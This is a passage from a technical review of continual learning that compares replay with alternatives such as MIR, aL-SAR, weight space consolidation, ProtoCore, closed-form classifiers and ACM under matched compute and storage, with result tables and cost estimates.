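The comparison is a little unfair to the networks because they receive labels only after each batch of 128 photographs, while the rule sees every label up to the previous photograph. But the correlation lasts much longer than one batch. The rule did no better than guessing only when Hammoud and colleagues tested it 16,384 photographs, or 128 batches, ahead. On the landmark stream, it did no better than guessing at 256 photographs ahead.

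Ghunaim and colleagues acknowledge that such correlations may have favored replay, and their extra tests suggest the effect could be large. They set aside 1% of the photographs, spread over the whole stream, and tested the models on those from earlier and later periods. On the fast stream, all methods scored within 1.1 points of replay, and MIR and GSS were slightly ahead of it. Replay's 11-point lead over GSS in online accuracy, which is measured on the next photographs to arrive, disappeared in this test.

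The methods that update most often may win because the places people photograph change quickly, in which case the ranking is fair. Or they may win mostly because fresh updates reveal which labels are common at the moment. In practice, few systems learn the correct answer for one photograph before they have to label the next, so counting this second effect would overstate how well a deployed model works.

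Near-future accuracy, which leaves a gap between training and test photographs, can distinguish these. Hammoud and colleagues did not evaluate MIR or GSS with it, so the question remains open for the slowest methods. They did use it to compare ways of choosing images for replay. On the Flickr stream, batches of half new and half old images, the mixture that Ghunaim and colleagues used, gave the best near-future accuracy by a clear margin, but retained about half as much old knowledge as uniform sampling. Some of the benefit of training on new images is therefore real, but it comes with more forgetting.

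The new measure changed other rankings. When the budget allowed only one update per batch, ACM did best on the landmarks with 29%. It stores the features of past images from a frozen network and labels a new image by its two closest matches. A classifier trained on a frozen network came second with 21%. On the Flickr photographs, plain replay and CosineFC led with about 13%. CosineFC came first on both datasets when the budgets were larger, with 38% on the landmarks at ten updates per batch and 16% on the Flickr photographs at five. It needs almost no more compute than replay, so low-compute methods still did best.

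Hammoud and colleagues caution that their measure may not capture adaptation perfectly, and that it removes correlations between labels but not between images. Before choosing a measure, an engineer can check a stream for label correlations by scoring a rule that repeats recent labels. If the rule does far better than chance, online accuracy will be misleading.

The label objection doesn't apply to the results of Prabhu and colleagues, who tested on separate images drawn from the whole period.

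### Other reasons for caution

Ghunaim and colleagues set the stream's speed to match replay's compute, which they defined as 1. Many streams are faster or slower, but their tests included both, which addresses most of this concern. A bigger gap is that every competing method they tested used at least as much compute as replay. Training on new images alone uses half as much, and training a classifier on a frozen network without replay uses a sixth. The landmark results show that methods like these can perform best when compute is very limited.

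The network was also far from having learned the data, with 20% accuracy on 712 regions, and a network in that state benefits from nearly any additional training. Methods that hold weights in place, or use compute to choose examples, will do badly by comparison. In the landmark tests, distillation closed two thirds of the gap as the budget grew tenfold, which suggests that the differences shrink when compute is plentiful.

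In both studies, replay also kept either all the old data or 40,000 images. A hospital that must delete its scans cannot use replay, so these results don't show which alternative it should choose. All the experiments were on image classification, with a correct label for every training image. Drawing equally from every class has no obvious equivalent when a language model trains on unlabeled text.

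### Later tests, and methods that beat plain replay

Arockiaraj and colleagues repeated the real-time test on four image datasets in 2026. At their budgets, even plain replay missed between half and five sixths of the batches. The table gives online accuracy in percent at the largest and smallest budgets.

| Method | CIFAR-100, large | CIFAR-100, small | CLEAR-100, large | CLEAR-100, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
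| Plain replay | 28.56 | 19.43 | 73.06 | 52.19 |
| ACE | 24.03 | 17.54 | 76.63 | 62.66 |
| LwF | 9.90 | 6.43 | 69.58 | 44.71 |
| MIR | 8.18 | 4.85 | 50.53 | 17.36 |
| GSS | 9.67 | 6.09 | 30.60 | 4.76 |
| aL-SAR | 23.96 | 18.92 | 65.58 | 58.07 |

The replication succeeded for the compute-heavy methods. RWalk, PoLRS, MIR and GSS all trailed replay on every dataset and at every budget. LwF trailed too, but it needs only a third more compute than replay, which can't by itself explain its collapse on CIFAR-100. Its settings were probably a poor fit for that dataset.

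However, ACE, which uses as much compute as replay, beat it on both CLEAR datasets at all three budgets, by more than ten points on CLEAR-100 at the smallest budget. aL-SAR, a method designed for tight budgets, lost much less accuracy than replay as compute shrank. DuoCL, the researchers' own method, beat all the others in every setting, by an average of 9.67 points over the best of them. These are online accuracies again, so the label objection may apply to them.

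aL-SAR comes from Seo, Koh and Choi (2024), in *Budgeted Online Continual Learning by Adaptive Layer Freezing and Frequency-based Sampling*, who matched methods on both FLOPs and total storage in bytes. They tested on separate images, which avoids the label problem. The table gives accuracy in percent, both averaged over training and at the end.

| Method | ImageNet, average | ImageNet, final | CLEAR-100, average | CLEAR-100, final |
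|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 20.01 | 32.60 | 31.56 | 44.90 |
| MIR | 7.45 | 17.04 | 23.24 | 34.92 |
| DER++ | 23.51 | 29.82 | 25.83 | 39.89 |
| X-DER | 27.46 | 34.47 | 23.01 | 33.70 |
| LiDER | 27.65 | 34.66 | 28.75 | 39.92 |
| aL-SAR | 33.24 | 35.02 | 38.65 | 47.56 |

On CLEAR-100, replay beat every older method. On ImageNet, LiDER and X-DER, which build on Dark Experience Replay, beat replay by about two points at the end and by more than seven on average. The storage limit may be the reason. The 5,736 MB allowed for ImageNet would hold about 38,000 uncompressed photographs, or 3% of the training set, and extra information about each stored image is more useful when few images are stored. But storage was limited on CLEAR-100 as well, so this can't be the whole explanation. Seo and colleagues ran each method only once on ImageNet, so the two-point differences at the end are uncertain.

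Whether such a comparison is fair depends on how researchers count compute. Seo and colleagues count MIR as using four times the compute of plain replay, while Ghunaim and colleagues count it as using 2.5 times. Both can be right because they measure the same overhead against different versions of replay. MIR's selection takes nine forward passes per batch. Seo and colleagues' replay trains on one stored batch per update, which takes as much compute as three forward passes. Ghunaim and colleagues' replay trains on a new batch and a stored batch, which takes as much as six.

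aL-SAR used 17% less compute than its competitors on ImageNet and 23% less on CLEAR-100. It saves compute by freezing some layers for some batches, but its accuracy comes mainly from how it picks stored images. It counts how often each image has recently been used in training, adjusts the count for training on similar classes, and favors the images with the lowest counts. The gradients that training already produces are enough to judge which classes are similar, so no extra passes are necessary. On CIFAR-100, this raised replay's final accuracy from 37.80% to 42.69% for 5% more compute. With layer freezing added, the method reached 42.55% with 10% less compute than plain replay.

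Prabhu and colleagues had found that clever selection did not justify the compute it used. The two results are compatible, because their selection methods used half the compute budget to score candidates, while aL-SAR gets its information with almost no extra compute. A method that improves replay with little or no extra compute is much more likely to keep its advantage in an equal-compute test than one that adds passes through the network.

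Several recent additions to replay require little extra computation. *Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) stores fixed reference features with each buffered example and needs very little computation beyond the usual passes. It reduced plain replay's forgetting by 8.41 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.96 on TinyImageNet. These figures measure only forgetting, which a method can lower by learning less, so accuracy on new data matters too. *Forget Less, Retain More* (2025) adds a light regularizer to replay, and its benefit held with roughly half the training compute on TinyImageNet.

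Replay can also lose to a method that uses no old data. *Layers Matter* (2026) compared it with EWC on CIFAR-100, where the largest replay buffer, 6,200 images, took up about as much storage as EWC's records. Replay won at every buffer size on ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, but every version of EWC beat it at every buffer size on a small network trained from scratch. Replay lost there even though each update used as many old images as new ones and so took about twice as much compute as an EWC update. On the same network, EWC with a buffer of 500 images also beat replay alone, even replay with 6,200 images.

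Researchers sometimes report savings in replayed examples instead of total compute. *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* (2025) replays few examples while the model learns a task, then runs a separate phase to restore what it lost. The paper measures cost as a percentage of the examples replayed in ordinary replay, which uses one old example for every new one. At 50%, total compute falls by only a quarter, because the model still trains on all the new examples.

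Another way to keep up with a fast stream is to use more hardware. *Ferret* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2025) splits the network's training across a pipeline, so that one batch can enter before the last has finished. This leaves some gradients slightly out of date, which the system corrects for. In tests on 20 benchmarks, it needed up to 3.7 times less extra memory than competing systems to reach the same online accuracy. The pipeline speeds up training without reducing the computation per example, so a fair test would give plain replay the same processors and pipeline.

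## Deciding how much past data to keep

Replay usually does well when every method gets the same compute, but engineers who use it still have to decide how many past examples to store. Storing more reduces forgetting, but it lengthens training if each update goes through the whole buffer, and a network with a very large buffer learns new classes more slowly.

### What each extra example buys

Cho and colleagues varied the buffer size on CIFAR-100, with ten new classes arriving at each of ten stages. At every stage, a small network trained on 5,000 new images and the buffer, which held from 20 to all 500 images of each earlier class. The table gives average accuracy in percent for plain replay, for WA, which adjusts the last layer after training, and for FOSTER, which doubles the network during a stage. The last column estimates how much training replay needs relative to the smallest buffer,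 assuming every stage makes the same number of passes over its images.

| Images kept per class | Replay | WA | FOSTER | Training needed by replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (4%) | 48.63 | 61.32 | 66.22 | 1.0 |
| 40 (8%) | 56.80 | 63.87 | 65.58 | 1.2 |
| 80 (16%) | 63.78 | 66.19 | 67.67 | 1.5 |
| 100 (20%) | 66.11 | 66.90 | 69.01 | 1.6 |
| 200 (40%) | 71.60 | 71.42 | 73.53 | 2.4 |
| 300 (60%) | 73.29 | 72.15 | 76.19 | 3.1 |
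| 400 (80%) | 75.71 | 73.83 | 77.28 | 3.9 |
| 500 (100%) | 77.02 | 74.09 | 78.07 | 4.7 |

Storing 40 images per class instead of 20 raises replay's accuracy by eight points and requires about 15% more training. Going from 400 to 500 raises it by 1.3 points and requires 20% more training. Disk space hardly matters, because the whole training set takes up 154 MB, which costs a third of a cent a month to store. An engineer can also store everything and keep the number of updates fixed, as Prabhu and colleagues did, but then the model trains on each image less often.

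A larger buffer can replace a more complicated method. FOSTER with 20 images per class and replay with 100 both reach about 66% accuracy. FOSTER takes four to five times as long to train as replay. If that ratio also holds for small buffers, replay reaches the same accuracy in 30% to 40% of the time, using 25 MB more storage. With 80% of the past data, FOSTER's lead over replay shrinks to 1.6 points. Similarly, on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, WA beat replay by 11 points with 20 images per class but trailed it by about one point with 600.

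A larger buffer also reduces the accuracy lost to frequent updates. When Cho and colleagues split the same classes into 20 stages instead of ten, FOSTER lost ten points and replay lost four with 20 stored images per class. With 200 stored images per class, FOSTER lost 1.7 points and replay lost 0.7. A team that updates weekly therefore has more reason to keep a large buffer than one that updates monthly.

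Which examples to keep matters much less than how many. Switching to reservoir sampling, which gives every example in a stream an equal chance of being kept, changed accuracy by at most 0.7 points with 20 images per class and 0.3 points with 200.

Theory offers some support for letting the buffer grow with the data. *Recovery Guarantees for Continual Learning of Dependent Tasks* (Peng, Tadipatri and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks that share one true function and whose inputs are transformations of earlier inputs. It proves that replay with equal weight on every task achieves the best possible error rate if the buffer keeps a constant fraction of each task's data. A buffer with a fixed total size, like iCaRL's, stops meeting this condition as data accumulates. The proof ignores constant factors, so it can't be used to choose between keeping 5% and 40%.

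### Why a large buffer slows new learning

As the buffer grows, new images make up less of the training mix. At the last CIFAR-100 stage, they are 74% of it with 20 stored images per class and only 10% when the buffer holds everything. If $\lambda$ is the share of new images, the average gradient is

$$\bar{g} = \lambda\, \bar{g}_{new} + (1-\lambda)\, \bar{g}_{past}$$

where $\bar{g}_{new}$ and $\bar{g}_{past}$ are the average gradients on new and stored images. The network already fits most of the stored images, so their gradient is small, and the updates shrink as $\lambda$ falls. Cho and colleagues conjecture that the network then reuses old features instead of learning new ones. Their derivation assumes that the two gradients point in nearly the same direction, although their appendix also suggests that they may conflict and partly cancel out.

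As evidence, they show that accuracy on each stage's new classes falls as the buffer grows. But a network with few stored images tends to guess new classes too often, which raises its accuracy on them, so some of the fall may come from losing that bias. Their training curves are better evidence. With all past data available, a network carried over from stage to stage fitted its training images less well than one reset before each stage.

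Their remedy, Weight Space Consolidation, changes the weights directly in five steps:

1. Save a copy of the weights at the start of the stage.
2. Train normally for the first quarter of the stage.
3. Score each weight by multiplying the size of its average gradient by its average squared gradient. Weights that consistently receive strong gradients score highest.
4. Leave the top 20% of weights alone and move the rest halfway back to their saved values.
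5. Train for the remaining time while keeping a running average of the weights, and use that average as the final model.

Averaging helps because a network that trains on a varied mixture keeps moving between several good solutions. Their average tends to lie in a flatter region, where small weight changes barely affect the loss.

With 200 images per class, the method reached 74.49% accuracy, compared with 71.60% for replay, in about the same training time. In a separate set of runs, the full method reached 73.57%, averaging alone 72.33%, and the reset alone 70.81%. The reset therefore didn't help by itself, which is unsurprising because it pulls the network back toward its old weights. Cho and colleagues conclude that it mainly makes the averaging more effective. Calling this step a reset that restores plasticity overstates what the experiment showed.

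### Continuing from the old model or starting again

If a carried-over network learns more slowly, a team could instead train a new network at every stage on the new images and the buffer. The table compares the two approaches on CIFAR-100, in percent.

| Images kept per class | New network each stage | Replay | Weight Space Consolidation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (4%) | 46.15 | 48.63 | 52.16 |
| 100 (20%) | 64.73 | 66.11 | 67.25 |
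| 200 (40%) | 69.96 | 71.60 | 74.49 |
| 300 (60%) | 76.02 | 73.29 | 75.97 |
| 400 (80%) | 78.94 | 75.71 | 77.71 |

The old network is more accurate while the buffer is small because its weights hold information about images that the team has discarded. Once the team keeps somewhere between 40% and 60% of the past data, that advantage no longer makes up for the old network's slower learning. A team that keeps nearly everything and cares only about accuracy would do better to train a new network from scratch.

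Retraining from scratch takes as much compute as replay if both make the same number of passes over the data, so continual learning saves compute only if the old network needs fewer passes. *Same accuracy, twice as fast* (Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars, 2025) tested whether it does. The experiment kept all the old data, trained a network on 70 CIFAR-100 classes, added the other 30, and counted the updates until accuracy on all 100 classes matched that of a network trained from scratch. Simply continuing to train never reached that accuracy, peaking at 65.26% against 65.92% from scratch.

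They then changed four parts of the training:

- **Starting weights.** They multiplied the old weights by 0.4 and added a little random noise, a technique called shrink-and-perturb.
- **Loss.** They added a penalty that pulls weights toward their original random values.
- **Choice of old images.** They drew the easiest 10% and the hardest 10% a tenth as often as the others, judging difficulty by how early the old network had learned each image.
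- **Learning rate.** They lowered it to its minimum in a quarter of the usual number of updates.

The quarter-length schedule failed on its own. With all four changes, the network matched the accuracy of ordinary training from scratch with 5.3 times fewer updates. The penalty also helps networks trained from scratch, and compared with that stronger baseline, the four changes together required 4.3 times fewer updates. On other image datasets, a half-length schedule needed 2.2 to 3.1 times fewer updates than ordinary training from scratch.

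How much training can be shortened depends on how much of the data is new. When the new classes made up half or more of the total, the quarter-length schedule no longer matched the stronger baseline, but a half-length one still did, with about 2.3 times fewer updates. Shrink-and-perturb is also less reliable than these results suggest. In tests by Cho and colleagues, it scored about a point below plain replay, even with all the past data in the buffer. A team that wants to shorten its training this way should first try it on one past update.

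### The same question for a small language model

Cho and colleagues also tested buffer sizes on TRACE, a sequence of eight tasks for language models that includes summarizing meetings, completing code and answering science questions. They used a version of Llama 3.2 with about a billion weights. They compared their method with replay and with model merging, which combines the weights of models trained on different tasks. Some merging methods average the weights after each task, while others keep all eight task models and combine them at the end, which takes much more GPU memory. The table shows the average score for each share of past data in the buffer, where 1 is a perfect score.

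| Method | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Averaging after each task | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Averaging all models at the end | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Task arithmetic (adds up each task's weight changes) | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Weight Space Consolidation | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

Training on each new task with no buffer scored 0.35, slightly better than replay with 20% of the past data. Scores stopped rising at 40% for replay and at 60% for the other methods. Weight Space Consolidation scored lower than averaging after each task with 20% of the past data, but one or two hundredths higher from 40% upward.

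That lead depends on one of the eight tasks, classifying statements about US monetary policy, where scores ranged from 0.01 to 0.57 across methods and buffer sizes. With an 80% buffer, Weight Space Consolidation scored 0.47 on this task and task arithmetic scored 0.28. Without this task, the two methods tie at about 0.45. Weight Space Consolidation also took 16% to 20% longer to train than replay, although the two took about the same time on images. Raising the buffer from 20% to 80% lengthened replay's training by 43%, from 315 to 449 minutes. For this model, there is little reason to replay more than about half the past data.

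### Trading stored examples for stored networks

Some methods keep old networks as well as old images, and a fair comparison has to charge them for the space. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Model or 603 Exemplars*, worked out the exchange rate for a ResNet-32, the small network that is standard on CIFAR-100:

$$\frac{463{,}504 \text{ weights} \times 4 \text{ bytes}}{3 \times 32 \times 32 \text{ bytes per image}} \approx 603 \text{ images}$$

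A ResNet-18 for ImageNet takes up as much space as 297 uncompressed photographs, or about 450 photographs stored as 100 KB files.

DER trains and keeps a new network at each stage, so it has ten networks after ten stages. The nine extra networks use as much memory as about 5,400 CIFAR images, on top of the 2,000 images that most methods may keep. When Zhou and colleagues gave iCaRL the same extra memory for images, its average accuracy rose from 62% to 70%. DER was still slightly more accurate than the other methods at that memory size, but by much less than the ten points or more reported in the original DER paper.

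At smaller budgets the ranking reversed. Ten networks fit only if each one was tiny, and storing one normal-sized network with more images worked better. With 23.5 MB in total, adding images eventually stopped helping, and using the space for a larger single network worked better. With about half as much space, there was no consistent rule for whether to add images or enlarge the network.

In the results of Cho and colleagues, DER scored 63.95% with 20 images per class, while replay scored 48.63%. DER's nine extra networks take up about as much storage as 54 more images per class. Interpolating between rows of the first table gives a rough estimate of 63% for replay with 74 images per class, so storage explains nearly all of DER's lead. It doesn't explain FOSTER's lead, because its one extra network takes up only as much storage as six images per class. FOSTER needs more training time to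 achieve its lead.

Zhou and colleagues also asked which parts of a network should be copied. The early layers barely changed between stages, and those of DER's ten networks produced very similar features, but the later layers changed a lot. Their method, MEMO, therefore copies only the last block at each stage and uses the saved memory to store more images. Averaged over all memory sizes, it was the best method on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100. Its margin over iCaRL was less than 0.5% on CIFAR-100 and 17% on ImageNet-100.

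Comparing methods by bytes alone makes storing networks look better than it is, because DER runs all its networks for every prediction and so has to keep them in working memory. A team with spare disk space and busy GPUs should prefer storing images, even where the two are equally accurate per byte.

### Condensed examples

Another way to save space is to replace many real images with a few artificial ones. *Memory-efficient Continual Learning with Prototypical Exemplar Condensation* (Nguyen, Dao et al., 2026) presents ProtoCore, which does this at the end of each training stage. ProtoCore computes the average features of each class, then adjusts an artificial image until the network gives it nearly the same features. To keep the search small, it uses a pretrained decoder, a network that turns a short list of numbers into an image. During later training, it adds random noise to the features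 of the stored images to imitate the variety within the real class.

On ImageNet with 100 stages, ProtoCore used 1.15 GB of disk space and 252.69 hours of training, about 170 of which went into making artificial images. iCaRL, with 20 real images per class, used 12.92 GB and 38.75 hours. At $3 per GPU-hour, ProtoCore's 214 extra hours cost about $640. At 2 cents per GB per month, the 11.8 GB it saves is worth about 24 cents a month. The storage savings would take 227 years to cover the extra training cost, or 23 years at 30 cents per GPU-hour.

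The storage saving may also be overstated. iCaRL's 20,000 images would take up about 3 GB at one byte per color value. The reported 12.92 GB is close to what they would need at four bytes per value, so storing them in an ordinary one-byte format would alone remove most of the difference.

ProtoCore uses more compute than iCaRL, but it is more accurate on the long ImageNet sequence. The table gives final accuracy in percent.

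| Method and images kept per class | CIFAR-100, 10 stages | ImageNet, 100 stages |
|---|---|---|
| iCaRL, 20 real | 25.92 | 5.05 |
| PBCS, 20 real, chosen by optimization | 35.95 | 6.01 |
| ADC, none | 18.68 | 5.97 |
| ProtoCore, 1 condensed | 18.26 | 6.57 |
| ProtoCore, 5 condensed | 31.17 | 9.03 |
| ProtoCore, 1 condensed and 20 real | 37.51 | 14.22 |

The cost figures are for two condensed images per class, which probably gives an accuracy between 6.57% and 9.03% on ImageNet. Adding 20 real images per class to one condensed image per class more than doubled the accuracy, for a few cents of storage a month. PBCS, which uses its compute to choose real images carefully, took 392 hours and scored only one point above iCaRL. All the ImageNet scores are too low for practical use, and the baselines look weak. iCaRL scored 25.92% on CIFAR-100 here and 49.95% in the tests by Cho and colleagues,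 although the two teams may have averaged differently.

Condensing makes more sense when one data center prepares the examples and many devices store them. At $1,100 for a 4 TB drive, the price in the section on scarce resources, 11.8 GB costs $3.24 per device. The $640 of compute would pay for itself after about 200 devices, or about 860 if the real images take one byte per value. Condensing has to happen centrally because ProtoCore needed 30.6 GB of GPU memory.

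Privacy is another possible reason. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the artificial images protect privacy because they differ from the real ones, but they did not test whether an attacker could recover information about the originals. A lawyer may still treat an image computed from patients' scans as patient data.

### Generated examples

Instead of storing images, a team can train a second network to generate them on demand. This generator has to learn each new class too, so it suffers from the same forgetting as the classifier. Errors can also build up, because each version of the generator learns the old classes from images made by the previous version.

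A generator with 100 million weights takes up 400 MB, as much as 4,000 photographs of 100 KB each, so it saves space only when it replaces a larger buffer. Training it and producing each example also take compute. Diffusion models, the most common kind of image generator, typically run a large network dozens of times per picture, whereas loading a stored photograph takes almost no compute.

Generated replay is therefore mainly an option when a rule forbids keeping the original data, and even then the generator may memorize some of it. Nguyen and colleagues describe the approach but left it out of their comparisons, so the table above doesn't show how well it would perform. A fair test would give plain replay as much disk space and compute as the generator uses.

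### Keeping nothing

Networks that start untrained lose a lot of accuracy when no past data is kept. When Cho and colleagues ran their CIFAR-100 test with no stored images, replay, which is then just training on new data, fell to 26.07% accuracy. WA reached 42.10% and DER 53.37%, but DER's nine extra networks take up as much memory as 54 images per class, and replay would reach about 59% with that many stored images. Weight Space Consolidation scored 29.83%, compared with 74.49% when it had 200 images per class.

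Newer methods perform better without a buffer than earlier ones did. NFL+, by Vahedifar and Zhang, trains the network in stages. When new classes arrive, it first trains only a new classifier for them. It then freezes that classifier and adapts the backbone and the old classifier, using distillation to preserve the old outputs. Finally, it trains everything together, again with distillation. An extra 1.56 MB network preserves the most important features of the old classes.

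On ImageNet in ten stages, NFL+ reached 38.42% accuracy with no stored images. With a buffer of 20,000 images, the best method, DyTox, reached 40.15%, while iCaRL reached only 12.45%. The buffer's 3 GB would cost about 6 cents a month, so the extra 1.7 points cost little if the rules allow storing the images. With 50 stages, NFL+ fell to 22.40% and DyTox to 24.50%. The comparison leaves out plain replay, the simplest way to use the buffer, so it doesn't show how well that would do. NFL+ also still forgets a lot, and in the ten-stage test its accuracy on earlier classes fell by an average of 38 points after it first learned them.

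NFL+ also works less well when the new images differ a lot from the old ones, because it relies on distillation. A hospital that adds a new type of scanner could have this problem and have no old scans to test the model on.

A strong pretrained network can reduce the need to store past data. Vahedifar and Zhang adapted their method to the pretrained ViT-B/16 and trained only small LoRA updates. With no stored images, the method reached 90.80% accuracy on CIFAR-100 in ten stages, and accuracy on earlier classes fell by only 1.85 points. Much of this performance probably comes from the pretraining, which covered many similar objects. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, accuracy was 63.40% with ten stages and 59.10% with 20.

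## Making each update cheaper

The backward pass takes about two thirds of the compute in an ordinary update, and *F-OAL* (2024) similarly reports that it takes 70% of training time. Training fewer layers avoids some of that work. Freezing the whole backbone and fitting only a small classifier to its features takes the least compute. A system that already runs the backbone to make predictions has those features, so learning from them adds very little compute.

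### A classifier built from running totals

A classifier this small doesn't need gradient steps, because a formula gives its best weights directly. Let $F_t$ hold the features of batch $t$, with one row per image and $d$ numbers in each row. Let $Y_t$ hold the labels, with a 1 in the column of the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The classifier is a matrix $W$ with one column of weights per class. It multiplies an image's features by $W$ and picks the class with the highest score. Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, chooses the $W$ that minimizes

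$$\sum_t \lVert F_t W - Y_t \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

The sum over batches pushes the score toward 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and the term with $\lambda$ keeps the weights small. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $W$ is zero, so

$$\Big(\sum_t F_t^\top F_t + \lambda I\Big) W = \sum_t F_t^\top Y_t$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Calling the two sums $G$ and $C$ gives

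$$W = (G + \lambda I)^{-1} C$$

$G$ records how strongly each pair of features occurs together, and each column of $C$ is the sum of the features of one class's images. When a batch arrives, the computer adds $F_t^\top F_t$ to $G$ and $F_t^\top Y_t$ to $C$, and can then discard the images.

Sums come out the same in any order, so a hundred small batches give exactly the same $W$ as one calculation on all the data. A new class adds a column to $C$ that starts at zero, which is correct because no earlier image belonged to that class. In *ACIL*, Zhuang, Weng and colleagues (2022) proved the same equality for a version that updates $W$ directly. They trained a backbone on the first group of classes, froze it and then added the rest, and accuracy was nearly the same whether the rest arrived in 5 stages or 50. The guarantee is only that the classifier matches ridge regression on all the data with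 the same frozen features, so retraining the whole network could still be much more accurate.

Suppose a backbone produces two features and $\lambda = 1$. Monday's batch has two cats with features (2, 0) and (1, 1), and Tuesday's has two dogs with features (0, 1) and (1, 2). The totals are

$$G = \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}5&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{Monday}} + \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&5\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{Tuesday}} = \begin{pmatrix}6&3\\3&6\end{pmatrix} \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

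with cats in the left column of $C$ and dogs in the right. The classifier is then

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}7&3\\3&7\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.45&-0.05\\-0.05&0.45\end{pmatrix}$$

On Monday night, the cat weights were 0.45 and 0.27. Tuesday's photographs, all of dogs, lowered the second weight to −0.05 because the second feature turned out to be stronger in dogs. A new image with features (2, 1) now scores 0.85 for cat and 0.35 for dog. Gradient training on Tuesday's images alone would mostly have taught the classifier to answer "dog".

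With ResNet-50's 2,048 features, $G$ takes up $2{,}048^2 \times 4$ bytes, or about 17 MB, regardless of the stream's length, which is as much space as 168 photographs of 100 KB. $C$ adds 8 KB per class. Updating $G$ takes about 8.4 million FLOPs per image, a thousandth of ResNet-50's forward pass. Rebuilding $W$ takes about 5.7 billion, less than a forward pass over one photograph. Rebuilding takes a larger share of the compute when images and batches are small. For ten CIFAR images and a ResNet-18, it takes about 12% as much compute as the forward pass, so it makes sense to update $G$ and $C$ every batch and rebuild $W$ less often.

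A linear classifier can miss patterns that depend on combinations of features. *RanPAC* (2023) therefore multiplies the features by a fixed random matrix and applies a nonlinear function, which produces a larger set of features that separates the classes better. This step needs no training, but doubling the number of features makes $G$ four times larger and the rebuild eight times slower.

F-OAL also uses a fixed-size matrix on frozen features and stores no past images. It scored 62.2% at telling aircraft models apart, compared with 36.4% for iCaRL and 35.7% for replay. On CIFAR-100 all three scored between 90% and 92%.

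The running totals count a photograph from three years ago as much as one from today, which is a problem if the right answers have changed. Multiplying $G$ and $C$ by a number slightly below 1 before each batch gradually reduces the influence of old data. All classes also share one inverse matrix, as *SPARCL* (2026) points out, so a large number of images from one class can shift the weights of every other class.

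The method stores no images, which Zhuang and colleagues present as a privacy protection. This protection is weak for rare classes, because if a class has only one image, its column in $C$ is exactly that image's features. A team that still has an image can easily delete its influence on the classifier by subtracting its contribution from both totals and rebuilding $W$, which gives the classifier the team would have had without that image. For the deletion to be complete, the backbone must also not have been trained on that person's data.

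### Looking up stored features

Another way to use frozen features is to store them. *Continual Learning in Deep Networks* (2021) defines a nearest-neighbor classifier as one that finds the stored examples closest to a new one and predicts from their classes.

*Online Continual Learning Without the Storage Constraint* (Prabhu, Cai and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACM, the lookup method that did well on landmarks in the near-future test. For each image, ACM extracts the features, finds the nearest stored ones and predicts the majority label among them. Once the true label arrives, it stores the new features with that label. It can therefore learn from a single example, and it keeps correctly classifying images it has already stored. An exact search through the 39 million Flickr photographs would need tens of millions of comparisons, but ACM searches a graph that links similar entries, which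 reduces this to a few hundred.

Prabhu and colleagues compared ACM with replay and other gradient-based methods. Those methods could replay any past image but were limited to the compute of one replay update per batch. ACM's online accuracy was higher by 35 points on the landmarks and 5 points on the Flickr photographs. On separate test images, it scored about 20 points higher at retaining old knowledge on both datasets. ACM needs only one forward pass per image, which the prediction requires anyway, while the replay run on the Flickr photographs cost over $2,000 on Google's cloud.

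Other classifiers on the same frozen features did much worse, including streaming linear discriminant analysis, a close relative of the closed-form classifier. On the Flickr photographs, even the best of them did no better than random guessing. A region contains beaches, streets and restaurants, so its photographs probably have no typical appearance that a single set of weights could capture, but a new photograph may still closely resemble a few old ones. ACM still led the other frozen-feature methods by 5 to 10 points on near-future accuracy. Replay and CosineFC overtook it on the Flickr photographs in the tests by Hammoud and colleagues, so its advantage on that stream depends partly on the measure.

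Distances become less informative when each image has thousands of features, so Prabhu and colleagues trained a small network on an early part of the stream to shorten ResNet-50's 2,048 features to 256. This raised online accuracy by over 30 points, compared with about 5 points for a backbone with only 512 features. When both used shortened features, the 512-feature backbone beat a ResNet-50 pretrained on a billion Instagram images, even though the ResNet-50 does better on ordinary benchmarks.

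At four bytes per number, 256 features need 1 KB, so the whole Flickr stream needs about 40 GB, or 80 cents a month in cloud storage. Searching the stored features takes 5 to 8 milliseconds on a 16-core processor. The forward pass takes about 10, so the search makes each prediction at least 50% slower. Prabhu and colleagues estimate that such a server could keep up with video at 30 frames a second for 71 years, storing about 900 GB a year at a cost of about $20.

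That estimate leaves out RAM. The search library keeps its index there, so the server would need close to a terabyte after the first year, before counting the links between entries. The 71-year figure also depends on extrapolating search times measured on 40 million entries to about 67 billion. ACM suits a stream of millions of labeled examples better than continuous video.

### Random features against learned ones

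Closed-form classifiers work without a pretrained backbone too, but not well enough to deploy. In *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations*, the researchers replaced the network with a fixed random formula to find out how much single-pass training from scratch really learns. Their method, RanDumb, flattens an image into a list of pixel values $x$ and computes

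$$\phi(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\left[\cos(\omega_1^\top x),\ \sin(\omega_1^\top x),\ \ldots,\ \cos(\omega_D^\top x),\ \sin(\omega_D^\top x)\right]$$

where the $\omega$ are random vectors that the researchers draw once, before any data arrives. Images with similar pixels get similar features. RanDumb keeps a running average of these features for each class and one matrix of how the features vary together. It assigns a new image to the class with the nearest average, after using the matrix to correct for features that are correlated or have a larger spread.

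The table shows final accuracy in percent when classes arrive one at a time and every method sees the data once. Replay and GDumb store 500 examples, and the other continual methods store none.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | miniImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 84.4 | 40.6 | 12.5 | 5.7 |
| GDumb | 91.0 | 50.7 | 8.2 | not reported |
| EWC | 10.1 | 10.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
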